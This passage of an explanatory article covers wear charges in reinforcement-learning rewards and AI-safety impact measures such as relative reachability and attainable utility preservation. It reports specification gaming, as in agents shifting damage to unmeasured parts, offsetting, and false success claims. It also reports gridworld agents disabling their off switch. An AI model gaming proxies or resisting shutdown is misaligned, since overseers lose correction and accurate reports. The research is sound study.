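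Suppose the agent can run the pump hard in two ways, at high speed or at high pressure. Both produce 14 a week and carry a 0.20 chance of wear. High speed and gentle running wear the bearings, while high pressure wears the seals. A gauge detects only bearing wear. The agent loses 50 each time the gauge changes from good to worn but isn't penalized for failures. The owner overhauls the pump whenever the gauge shows wear.

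| How the agent runs the pump | Output | Expected charge | Agent's score | Owner's long-run earnings per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gently | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Hard, at high speed | 14 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard, at high pressure | 14 | 0 | 14 | −6 |

Without a charge, the agent would have no reason to prefer high pressure to high speed. If it used high speed, the owner would earn 4 a week. With the charge, the agent switches to high pressure and the gauge never shows wear. The owner then loses 6 a week because every pump runs until it fails. The charge leaves the owner 10 a week worse off, partly because the owner also uses the gauge to decide when to overhaul.

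The owner would eventually notice pumps failing despite good readings and could add a sensor for the seals. This solves the problem if bearings and seals are the only parts that matter. If the agent can shift the damage to another part, the owner has to keep adding sensors. The flat charge for battery use has a similar gap, because it ignores how deeply the battery is discharged in each cycle.

Reducing the reward for output can help, but the charge may have to change too. Suppose the designer counts at most 10 of output a week. With the charge, the agent scores 7.5 for running the pump gently and 10 for running it at high pressure, so the damage still moves to the seals. Without the charge, the agent scores 10 either way and has no reason to disobey an instruction to run gently. Capping output and removing the charge is the closest equivalent to the fixed wage, and it relies on the agent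 following instructions that don't affect its reward.

An operator can also tamper with the index itself, for example by winding back an odometer. Keeping the agent from changing the gauge's records protects the bearing reading, but even an honest reading omits the seals, so the owner needs another measurement for them. A charge based on the agent's own reports has neither protection. In Su's model, an agent that earns a bonus for claiming success always claims it unless somebody checks.

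### Sending an independent inspector

An inspector who doesn't answer to the operator can catch false reports and examine parts that the index omits. Checking only some of the pumps can be enough, provided the operator doesn't know in advance which ones. If the penalty is 50 when an inspector finds that a good pump has become worn during the week, gentle running is the better choice when the inspector checks more than about 53 percent of pumps. If the inspector checks only a quarter, the penalty has to be above about 107.

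Inspections can therefore be useful even when they don't change what the owner does with the machine. An owner who finds overhauls too expensive doesn't need inspections to plan repairs, but could still use them to support a charge that discourages the operator from running the machine hard.

An inspector usually sees a machine's condition, not the actions that caused it. Two drivers often share a New York taxi, for example, so a worn part doesn't show which of them was careless. Splitting the repair bill gives each driver too little reason to take care, and charging both in full collects twice the cost of the damage. A designer with two AI agents can subtract the full loss from both rewards, because the deductions don't have to add up to the owner's actual loss. Each agent then takes full account of the wear it causes, although the other agent's actions add noise to the deduction.

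Inspection can't support a penalty for damage the inspector can't detect. Extra starts at older coal plants, for example, cause damage slowly, so an agent could finish its task and pass an inspection before any cracks appeared. A later penalty would come too late to change that agent's behavior, unless its training had already penalized similar choices for their delayed damage.

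## How is a charge for wear written into a learning agent's reward?

A designer can account for wear in an agent's training in three ways. The reward can include a wear charge at every step. It can include a handover value, which credits or charges the agent for the system's condition when the task ends. Or the designer can leave the reward unchanged and limit total wear.

Suppose an agent takes over a good pump for one week, then returns it to an owner who will keep using it for years.

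| What the designer sets | Run gently | Run hard | Leave idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Output, less a penalty of 200 for a failed pump | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Output, less 50 for returning a worn pump | 7.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Output only, with a limit of 0.05 on the chance of wear | 10 | Not allowed | 0 |

A pump's condition drops by at most one step a week, so a pump that starts in good condition can't fail during this task. The failure penalty therefore never applies, however large it is, and hard running scores higher, 14 to 10. A charge of 50 for returning a worn pump makes hard running score lower, as it did for the operator who leased the pump.

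The limit works here only because it exactly matches the odds of wear under gentle running. Over many weeks the problem becomes a constrained MDP, and the agent uses all the wear the limit allows. If the owner overhauls worn pumps promptly and the limit is an average of 0.10 steps of wear a week, the agent runs the pump hard one week in three, and the owner earns 6.33 a week instead of 7.5. At a limit of 0.03, the agent leaves the pump idle two weeks in five and the owner earns 4.5. A charge can be set less precisely, since anything between about 27 and 200 makes the agent run this pump gently. A limit is still useful as a backup. If the designer set the charge too low, at 20, the agent would run the pump hard every week and the owner would earn 4, but adding the limit of 0.10 would raise that to 6.33.

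### Why weekly charges and a handover value add up

The potential, Φ(*s*), is the value the designer gives to condition *s*. For the pump, the relative values are 0 for good, −50 for worn and −200 for failed. Each week the reward includes the change in potential, Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose the pump is good for two weekly readings, then worn for two. The three changes in potential are 0, −50 and 0. They add up to −50, the final potential minus the first, because the potentials in between cancel. If the agent then overhauls the pump, it pays 50 for the work and the potential rises by 50, so the changes add up to zero. Weekly charges and a single handover charge therefore give the same total for every history and differ only in when the agent receives them.

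With a discount factor γ, the weekly term becomes γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), and its discounted total over *N* weeks is

γ^*N* Φ(*s*_*N*) − Φ(*s*₀).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this term as a form of reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent toward good behavior sooner. They proved that adding the term leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that this is because the agent can't affect the starting condition, and the final term shrinks to zero over an endless future if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. At a weekly γ of 0.99, a charge of 50 due in ten years is worth about 0.27 today.

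If the reward already covers all future output and repair bills, a wear charge in this form can't change the best policy. The agent already loses reward by wearing out the pump. The charge matters only if the reward leaves out some of those future effects, for example because the task ends early or the owner's repair bills aren't counted.

Even a redundant charge can make learning easier. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) points out that if the potential equals the true value of each state, every state has a value of zero under the new reward. The agent then only has to compare immediate rewards. Maintenance models calculate these values, so they can supply the potential.

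The credits and charges have to balance. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding toward a goal but lost nothing for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point. A pump agent that receives 50 for every overhaul but loses nothing when the pump becomes worn has a similar incentive. Because overhauls cost it nothing, it runs the pump hard and collects 14 a week while the owner earns 4. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any added reward that isn't potential-based may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

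### When the task ends

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can change the best policy in tasks that end, because the final state's potential remains in the total reward and depends on what the agent did. In one example, an agent can finish in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping and a discount factor of γ, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly chooses the first whenever γ is above about 0.10.

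This also affects endless tasks, because designers usually train agents on short stretches of them. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the agent's total score then depends on the state each stretch ends in.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops. This is right if the original reward is correct and the shaping is only meant to speed up learning. For the pump, it would remove the protection. The last week's term would be 0 − Φ(*s*), which cancels every earlier charge, and hard running would again score 4 more than gentle running in the one-week task. A designer who wants to protect capacity has to keep the final term, which is the handover value, because the original reward misvalues what happens after the task.

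The charge also gives the agent a reason to repair. Suppose the agent receives a worn pump for one week. If it overhauls the pump and runs it gently, its expected score is −50 + 10 − 2.5 = −42.5. If it skips the overhaul, it earns 10 but hands over a pump that is still worn or has failed, for an expected score of 10 − 57.5 = −47.5. Deferring the overhaul by a week therefore lowers the expected score by 5. Adding back 50 for the pump's initial condition changes the scores to 7.5 and 2.5, which doesn't affect the choice but avoids penalizing the agent for wear it didn't cause.

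A wrong handover value is as harmful as the wrong potential in Grześ's example. If the owner will scrap the pump when the task ends, the right value for every condition is zero, and charging 50 would make the agent protect the pump needlessly.

### An impatient agent needs the full charge

A discount factor can make an agent give too little weight to the distant future even when the task never ends. An agent with a weekly discount factor of 0.90 runs a good pump hard and never overhauls it. Adding γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward, with γ also set to 0.90, doesn't help because, by Ng and colleagues' theorem, it leaves the best policy unchanged.

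The reason is that later gains cancel the charge. When the pump becomes worn, the agent loses 0.90 × 50 = 45. For every later week that the pump stays worn, the term is 0.90 × (−50) + 50, so the agent gains 5. At a discount factor of 0.90, an endless series of these gains is worth 45 at the time of the charge, so the wear carries no net penalty.

To correct the agent's impatience, the designer has to remove the agent's discount factor from the term and charge the full fall in value, Φ(*s*) − Φ(*s′*). The best action then scores 7.5 in every condition:

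| Condition and action | Output less repair bill | Expected change in potential | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run gently | 10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Good, run hard | 14 | −10 | 4 |
| Worn, overhaul and run gently | −40 | +47.5 | 7.5 |
| Worn, run gently | 10 | −7.5 | 2.5 |

No action in any condition scores more than 7.5, so the agent can't gain by accepting a lower score in one week to raise its score in another, and the same plan is best at every discount factor. If the owner also discounts the future, the charge for wear should use the owner's discount factor and the values calculated with it.

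### When the agent receives the charge

A handover value and weekly charges add up to the same total, but an agent may learn much faster from one than the other. A charge for the pump's actual condition depends partly on luck. In the one-week task, gentle running beats hard running by 3.5 on average, but the agent loses either 50 or nothing each time. It would have to try each pace about 170 times before the gap was twice its standard error. If the designer instead deducts the expected wear, 2.5 or 10, one trial of each pace is enough to show the gap.

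To calculate the expected charge, a designer needs accurate odds and a reliable record of how the agent ran the pump. Charging for the pump's actual condition requires an inspection instead. The designer can use expected charges during the task and correct the total when an inspector examines the pump at the end.

Batteries pose a further difficulty because their wear depends on whole cycles rather than single steps. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wear penalty applied only at the end of a cycle comes long after the decisions that caused it, which makes learning slow and unstable. The paper instead applies a stand-in penalty at every step.

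Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, had already found another way to charge at every step. Earlier controllers used a flat charge per unit of energy, averaged from past cycles. Kwon and Zhu added three numbers to the state, the battery's charge levels at its last three switches between charging and discharging. These are enough for rainflow counting to work out the depth of the present cycle. If *d* is that depth and *D*(*d*) the damage from a cycle that deep, the charge for each step is

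*D*(new *d*) − *D*(old *d*).

With Kwon and Zhu's damage function, discharging another 10 percentage points costs about 1.7 times as much when the cycle is already 50 points deep as when it is 10 points deep. The step charges telescope, as the pump's do, and Kwon and Zhu prove that they add up to the full cost of the cycles. This is exact only if a cycle of zero depth costs nothing, but their function gives such a cycle a fixed cost, which the step charges leave out.

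Two controllers were trained on real electricity prices and grid signals, one with the new charge and one with the flat charge, and compared on 60 days of test data. The new charge gave the better total result in 73 percent of the test cases, and in 82 percent when the cost of damage was doubled. Most of the gain came from less battery wear, not from better trading.

The state has to include whatever past events affect the next charge. Otherwise, the same action in what looks like the same state will sometimes bring a small charge and sometimes a large one, and the agent can't learn why.

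An agent that knows its own condition doesn't necessarily have a reason to preserve it. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) trained simulated robots to estimate the remaining strength of each joint from their last ten steps. On flat ground, this raised a two-legged robot's average score with weakened joints from 14.89 to 52.14. A robot trained with weakened joints but no estimate scored 16.86. But the simulation weakened joints at random, regardless of what the robots did, so they learned to cope with damage but couldn't learn to avoid it.

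### A heat pump that pays for every start

In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) charged an agent controlling a simulated home heat pump for each compressor start, since starts are a main cause of compressor wear. They divided a replacement cost of about €2,000 by a rated life of about 150,000 starts and subtracted the result, €0.0133 per start, from the agent's reward, with a surcharge for starts less than an hour apart. The reward also subtracted the electricity bill and a penalty for letting the room get too hot or too cold.

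Every 15 minutes, the agent set the compressor's power anywhere from zero to full. The agent's state included whether the compressor had just been on and for how long, since a start depends on what came before. The discount factor was 0.99 per 15 minutes, so a replacement bill a month away would have counted for almost nothing. The charge for a start applied immediately, which avoided this discounting.

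Ahmed and colleagues trained two agents on the same reward with different learning algorithms. Soft actor–critic (SAC) gives an agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) has no comparable bonus in their account. They then tested both in a more detailed simulator for two periods of 14 days:

| Controller | Starts per day, peak heating period | Starts per day, typical period |
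|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 4.29 | 2.64 |

An agent can reduce this wear charge to zero by never running the compressor or by never stopping it. The comfort penalty rules out the first option, because the house would freeze, and the SAC agent ran the compressor continuously.

Modern heat pumps run their compressors continuously at varying power, so this may be a good result. But in the simulation, the compressor counted as on at anything above 0.1 percent of capacity, and the SAC agent sometimes ran it at about that level. Ahmed and colleagues say that a real compressor's minimum is 10 to 20 percent, so a real one might have had to stop. The charge also doesn't cover wear from long hours of running. Compared with the built-in controller, the SAC agent reduced discomfort by 91 percent in the peak period and raised electricity cost by 11.5 percent.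 In the typical period, it reduced discomfort by 33 percent and raised electricity cost by about 53 percent.

The experiment doesn't show how much the wear charge contributed, because it didn't include an agent trained without one. SAC encourages varied actions, which may have kept the compressor running even without the charge. The PPO agent's frequent starts cost it only about 6 cents a day in the peak period, which may have been too little to affect its learning. The two agents had the same reward but behaved differently, so a designer can't assume that a sensible price for wear will produce sensible behavior, and someone has to count the starts to check.

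### A robot that earns more when its tools last

In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) used something closer to a handover value. They trained a robot arm in simulation to use 3D-printed tools to push a 2-kilogram object across a carpeted surface or open a door. After each attempt, a structural model calculated the stress in every part of the tool, and rainflow counting split the stress record into cycles. The model then added up the share of life that each cycle used. If an attempt uses 1 percent of the life of a tool's weakest spot, the tool can survive 99 more like it.

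The robot received a lifespan reward at the end of an attempt only if it completed the task. Without that condition, it could have earned the reward by barely touching the object. Wu and colleagues then credited part of the reward to earlier steps. In the pushing task, each step received 5 percent less than the step after it. Unlike a potential-based term, these credits don't cancel. Over a 20-step attempt, they add up to about 13 times the original reward, so spreading the reward also increased the weight on lifespan.

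When the reward included a charge for wear, the robot's simulated tools lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long in the pushing task as when it was trained only to complete the task. In the door task, they lasted 4.61 and 6.49 times as long. The robot still opened the door every time and pushed objects almost as accurately. It had learned to press with the stronger parts of each tool.

Wu and colleagues also used real tools until they broke, with three trials for each combination:

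| Task and tool | Uses when trained for the task only | Uses when also trained for lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | Over 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | Over 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

Some trials were stopped before the tool broke, so two of the figures are minimums. The tools also had small notches cut into them to make them fail sooner, so the comparison between robots is more informative than the number of uses itself.

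Another robot learned to minimize the twisting force on its arm, which is easier to measure than stress inside the tool. This worked less well on all four tools and particularly badly on one, because a light push in the wrong place can still put high stress on a weak part of the tool. The force is a condition index that does not reflect some of the damage.

The size of the lifespan reward also mattered. A fixed formula, 1 − 1/(remaining life), produced much less improvement. Doubling a tool's life from 100 uses to 200 adds only 0.005 to that reward. Wu and colleagues instead compared each lifespan with those from up to 500 recent successful attempts, so that an unusually good result always earned a reward near 1. This gives the robot a clear signal, but a designer can't tell from it how much slower the robot should work to save a tool.

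The robot also has no information about how worn its current tool is, so it uses a nearly broken tool the same way as a new one. Wu and colleagues suggest training several policies and switching between them as damage builds up.

### Choosing the figures

Expressing output, repairs and wear in money lets designers check the wear charge against real bills, as with the €0.0133 per start. For a plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill, *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead combines an efficiency bonus, a degradation index and squared errors in following a power target, each with its own weight. The version that penalizes degradation also uses different weights for the power target than the version without the penalty, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of pricing wear.

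The baseline should be Keynes's idle, well-maintained system. In the earlier example, user cost was 7 for a machine that lost 10 in value over the week. If the week's output is worth 8, running the machine leaves the owner 1 better off. An agent charged 7 for the wear will accept the job, but one charged the full 10 will turn it down if it can.

Whoever bears the later costs, usually the owner, should set the handover value, not the operator or the agent. Wear must also be valued the same from one task to the next. If one agent loses only 20 for handing over a worn pump while the next gets the full 50 for restoring it, the first agent runs the pump hard, like the operator with a deposit of 20, and the owner loses the difference.

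A similar gap can appear when prices change during a task. Suppose the price of going from good to worn rises from 50 to 80 because overhauls become more expensive. An agent that wore the pump before the rise and overhauls it afterwards has lost only 50 for damage that costs the owner 80. If the agent can foresee the rise, the reward should also deduct 30 when the price changes while the pump is worn. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) emphasizes that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed, but that many current systems revise their added rewards during training.

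An agent charged for wear may also do too little work. With the right charge, this isn't a problem for the pump, because running gently scores 7.5 and idling scores 0. If the right charge is uncertain, the designer can require a minimum output or charge the agent for any output the owner has to buy elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' method, which rewards a long tool life only after a completed task, also prevents idling. But once the robot can no longer finish a task, breaking the tool doesn't lower its reward. Charging for wear whether or not the task succeeds, and charging separately for missing output, encourages the agent to work but stop before it ruins the equipment.

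## How do AI safety's penalties for lost options compare?

A wear charge needs a value for every condition the system might be in. A designer can work these out for a pump, but nobody can list everything that a household robot or an office agent might damage. AI safety researchers have developed penalties, called impact measures, that don't need such a list. They reason that serious damage usually leaves fewer things possible afterwards. For example, a broken vase can no longer hold flowers. A designer can therefore penalize an agent for closing off possibilities without knowing which ones matter.

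Each of these penalties compares the state the agent has produced with a baseline and multiplies the difference by a weight. They vary in which baseline they use and how they measure the difference.

### Relative reachability

Earlier methods rewarded an agent for staying able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why this isn't enough. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette can't return to its starting state whatever else it does, so it loses no more reward if it also breaks a vase, or a hundred vases.

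Their alternative starts from the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies E[γ^*N*],

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*. With γ at 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If the agent is in state *s* and the baseline is *s′*, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |*S*| states:

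*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ_*y* max(*R*(*s′*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

Gains in reachability don't count. The agent's reward is its task reward minus β*d*, where β is the weight.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated floor plans made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Both routes put the starting state out of reach, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. An agent penalized only for losing the starting state therefore took the shortest route. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere, and an agent trained with this penalty took the longer route.

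This measure ranks wear and failure correctly if the agent can order overhauls but cannot replace a failed pump. Ignoring discounting, all three conditions are still reachable from a worn pump, so the penalty for wear is zero. Failure puts two of the three out of reach, so its penalty is 2/3. Failure should have the larger penalty, since it loses the owner about 7,450, while wear loses 50. But if the owner can buy a new pump for 200, every condition is always reachable and the penalty for failure is also zero. Reachability leaves out the cost of getting back to a condition, a gap that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge and suggest filling with an extra term.

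Discounting makes the formula penalize an overhaul but not wear. With γ at 0.99 a week, the penalty for an overhaul is about 0.03 and the penalty for wear is zero. An overhaul is instant but wearing out a pump takes weeks, so a worn pump can reach the worn and failed conditions sooner than a good pump can, and the good condition just as soon. The formula counts access to a failed pump as an option worth keeping. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would solve the problem but would again require the designer to assign values to individual states.

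### Three baselines

The same paper shows how much depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | The agent's state is compared with | Bad incentive it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | To stop changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | To undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | To leave delayed harm in motion |

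In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer who will eat it. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability agent took the dish off the belt, because eating sushi is irreversible. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

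*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of it when they revised their paper.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues also replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and then did its best at that goal. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

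penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent's reward is then

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Suppose two goals are worth 10 and 6 after doing nothing, and 8 and 7 after some action. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so a weight λ of 0.67 reduces the reward by 0.67 × 3/16, or about 0.13.

The auxiliary goals can be random. In the gridworlds, each state received a random value between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that might break expensive equipment. Many goals require the equipment, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the designers' actual goal. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in their tests.

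The absolute value bars in the formula make AUP penalize gains as well as losses, to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. In one gridworld, the agent can disable its off switch and so gain time to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this, and agents using either relative reachability or a losses-only version of AUP disabled the switch. The agent using full AUP left it alone and passed all five tests.

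### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave these penalties a firmer basis in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They therefore give the agent an auxiliary reward for being able to complete a randomly drawn future task. If task *i* is to reach some state, and the agent needs *N*ᵢ(*s*) steps to get there from *s*, the task contributes E[γ^*N*ᵢ(*s*)].

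This reward alone makes the agent take the sushi, since some future task might involve it. The remedy is to run a baseline policy from the start of the task, reaching state *s′*, and to count

E[γ^max(*N*ᵢ(*s*), *N*ᵢ(*s′*))].

If a future task is 3 steps from the agent's state but 5 from the baseline, the agent gets γ⁵, so it gains nothing by being closer. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, an agent with no other reward can't do better than follow the baseline. The method creates the same incentives as relative reachability in such a world.

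They compared it with a reward for keeping the starting state within reach. The second column below counts how often the agent took the sushi, and the third counts boxes pushed into irreversible positions while it collected two coins:

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi taken, per run | Boxes stuck, per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Way back to the start | 0 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 |
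| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 |

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) later recast the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its objective only after it has begun to act. The agent's best strategy is to maximize expected performance over the plausible objectives. This resembles the case of the irreplaceable pump, whose owner does better to keep it until they learn whether the plant will close.

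### Beyond small gridworlds

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with 1,000 states requires a million comparisons. The exact future-task method ran out of memory even with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty.

*SafeLife* is a harder test, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors and an agent can disturb a fragile pattern just by walking past. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that reachability and AUP needed more research before they could be used in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in the game with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a small network to compress the agent's view into one number, and the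 auxiliary goal was to raise that number. They counted disturbances to green patterns as side effects, and the task reward did not account for these disturbances.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more fragile ones | 63% | Lower |
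| Remove patterns from a still world | About 75% | Similar |

One arbitrary goal helped, which is impressive, but a crude penalty for changing any cell from its starting value protected the green patterns better in the last two tasks. The crude penalty failed only where new cells kept appearing, and there the agent usually earned nothing. The choice of goal also mattered. A goal made by combining parts of the view at random cut side effects by 48 percent in the second task and had no effect in the fourth.

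### Where the penalty equals the wear charge

Suppose an AUP agent has one auxiliary goal, the owner's net earnings from next week onward, and its baseline is an idle week. A good pump stays good through an idle week, so compared with idling, the expected loss in those earnings is 2.5 for a gentle week and 10 for a hard one. With no scaling and a weight of 1, the penalty equals the wear charge.

Scaling the penalties would obscure this. At a weekly discount factor of 0.99, a good pump's future earnings after an idle week are worth about 745, and dividing by that figure shrinks the penalties to about 0.003 and 0.013. The designer would have to set the weight at about 745 to restore the wear charge, and any weight below about 400 would make the agent run the pump hard. Scaling suits gridworlds, where the task reward is 1 and the auxiliary goals have no units. If the designer measures both the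 task reward and the auxiliary goals in money, scaling only makes the weight harder to set.

### Where they part

The first difference appears once the pump is worn. Suppose an agent receives a worn pump for one week and pays for any overhaul itself. The baseline is still to do nothing, and the weight is 1.

| What the agent does | Score with a charge for wear and a credit for repair | Score if only losses count | Score if any change counts |
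|---|---|---|---|
| Overhauls, then runs gently | 7.5 | −42.5 | −92.5 |
| Runs gently without an overhaul | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Leaves the pump idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overhauling the pump raises the owner's future earnings by 50. A penalty on absolute change subtracts 50 from the agent's reward for this improvement, on top of the repair bill. A penalty on losses subtracts nothing but also adds nothing, so the agent still skips an overhaul it has to pay for. If the owner paid the bill, the agent penalized only for losses would overhaul the pump, while the other would still refuse. A machine's owner therefore has good reason to penalize only losses, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does, and to protect the off switch in some other way.

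A more serious gap is that a no-action baseline doesn't penalize neglect. For the machine that ran all week without grease, user cost was 7, but the penalty under this baseline is only 4. An agent that leaves the machine idle and ungreased gets no penalty, although the owner is 3 worse off. The inaction and stepwise baselines both have this gap because they compare the agent's action with doing nothing, which includes not greasing the machine.

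This is deliberate. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues write that the baseline represents "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action". Harm the agent didn't cause isn't its side effect. That makes sense for a robot crossing a stranger's living room, but an agent that has taken over a machine's care is responsible for greasing it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a reference for measuring impact, not a standard of performance. It also describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always leaves the decision to a person. If that person maintains equipment well, the comparison comes close to using Keynes's baseline.

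The AUP formula doesn't require ∅ to mean idleness, though. For the pump, the designer can define ∅ as "overhaul the pump if it is worn, then leave it idle". If the auxiliary goal leaves out this week's repair bill, the agent with the worn pump scores −42.5 for overhauling it and running it gently, and −47.5 for running it gently as it is, so it orders the overhaul. A handover value gives the same scores.

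Random goals don't include repair bills or the price of output. If a pump can be good, worn or failed, and each condition gets a random value, the failed pump ranks highest under one goal in three. Under a goal that ranks the good pump highest, wear carries no penalty, because an instant overhaul restores the pump and the goal doesn't include the overhaul's cost of 50. Random goals work best for damage that blocks many goals and can't be repaired, but most wear can be repaired and blocks few goals.

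*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a similar example. An agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It can choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste or one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and it picks the toxic waste because it has less mass. Increasing the penalty's weight only makes the agent shut the plant down, so the designer has to specify which waste is harmful.

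### Losses that escape a stepwise measure

A stepwise baseline includes whatever is already going wrong. The agent described earlier deleted nine of a database's ten copies, one at a time. Each deletion drew only a small penalty because the agent could have made another copy at the next step. If a disk fault then has a 1 percent chance each week of destroying the last copy, and the data is worth 1,000, the owner loses an average of 10 each week without a new copy. The stepwise penalty for not making one is zero, because doing nothing carries the same risk. A wear charge includes the 10 because it compares the database's value at the start and end of the week.

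Turner and colleagues found a related flaw when they ran the off-switch test. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays switched on. At their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 and being off is worth 0. But the one-step penalty for disabling the switch at the first opportunity is only 1, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable it at the next step. The version of AUP that used this one-step comparison failed the test.

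Their solution was to simulate several further steps of doing nothing after each choice and compare the results. This also detects the effect of dropping a vase from a tower, even though the vase is still intact one step later. Lindner and colleagues object that the simulated agent can't finish what it starts. For example, it can jump but can't prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

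### The dispute over offsetting

Even with these simulations, the stepwise baseline can discourage cleaning up. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door earns no reward.

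Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to a baseline that runs from the start of the task. To stop the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, they suggest rewarding it for every step in which the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues, who consider the problem unsolved, raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent this offsetting may also make the agent accept other harm. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off.

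*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) proposes a compromise in which the agent compares whole plans over a limited period. For example, the agent would close a door it had just opened, but it wouldn't try to reverse changes from long ago, which people may now rely on.

Putting a value on the outcome avoids the dispute. Suppose the intact vase is worth 20. Opening the door lowers the expected value by 20 and closing it restores it, so the agent closes the door. Taking the vase off the belt adds 20 and putting it back loses 20, so the agent leaves it off. This works because the adjustment can be positive or negative and depends on the vase's value rather than its distance from a baseline. However, the designer has to know that the vase matters, and these methods were meant to work without that knowledge. Naiff and Goel describe an earlier penalty whose total, like that of a potential,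 depends only on the final state. But it measures distance from the baseline, so it would still reward an agent for letting the vase break.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

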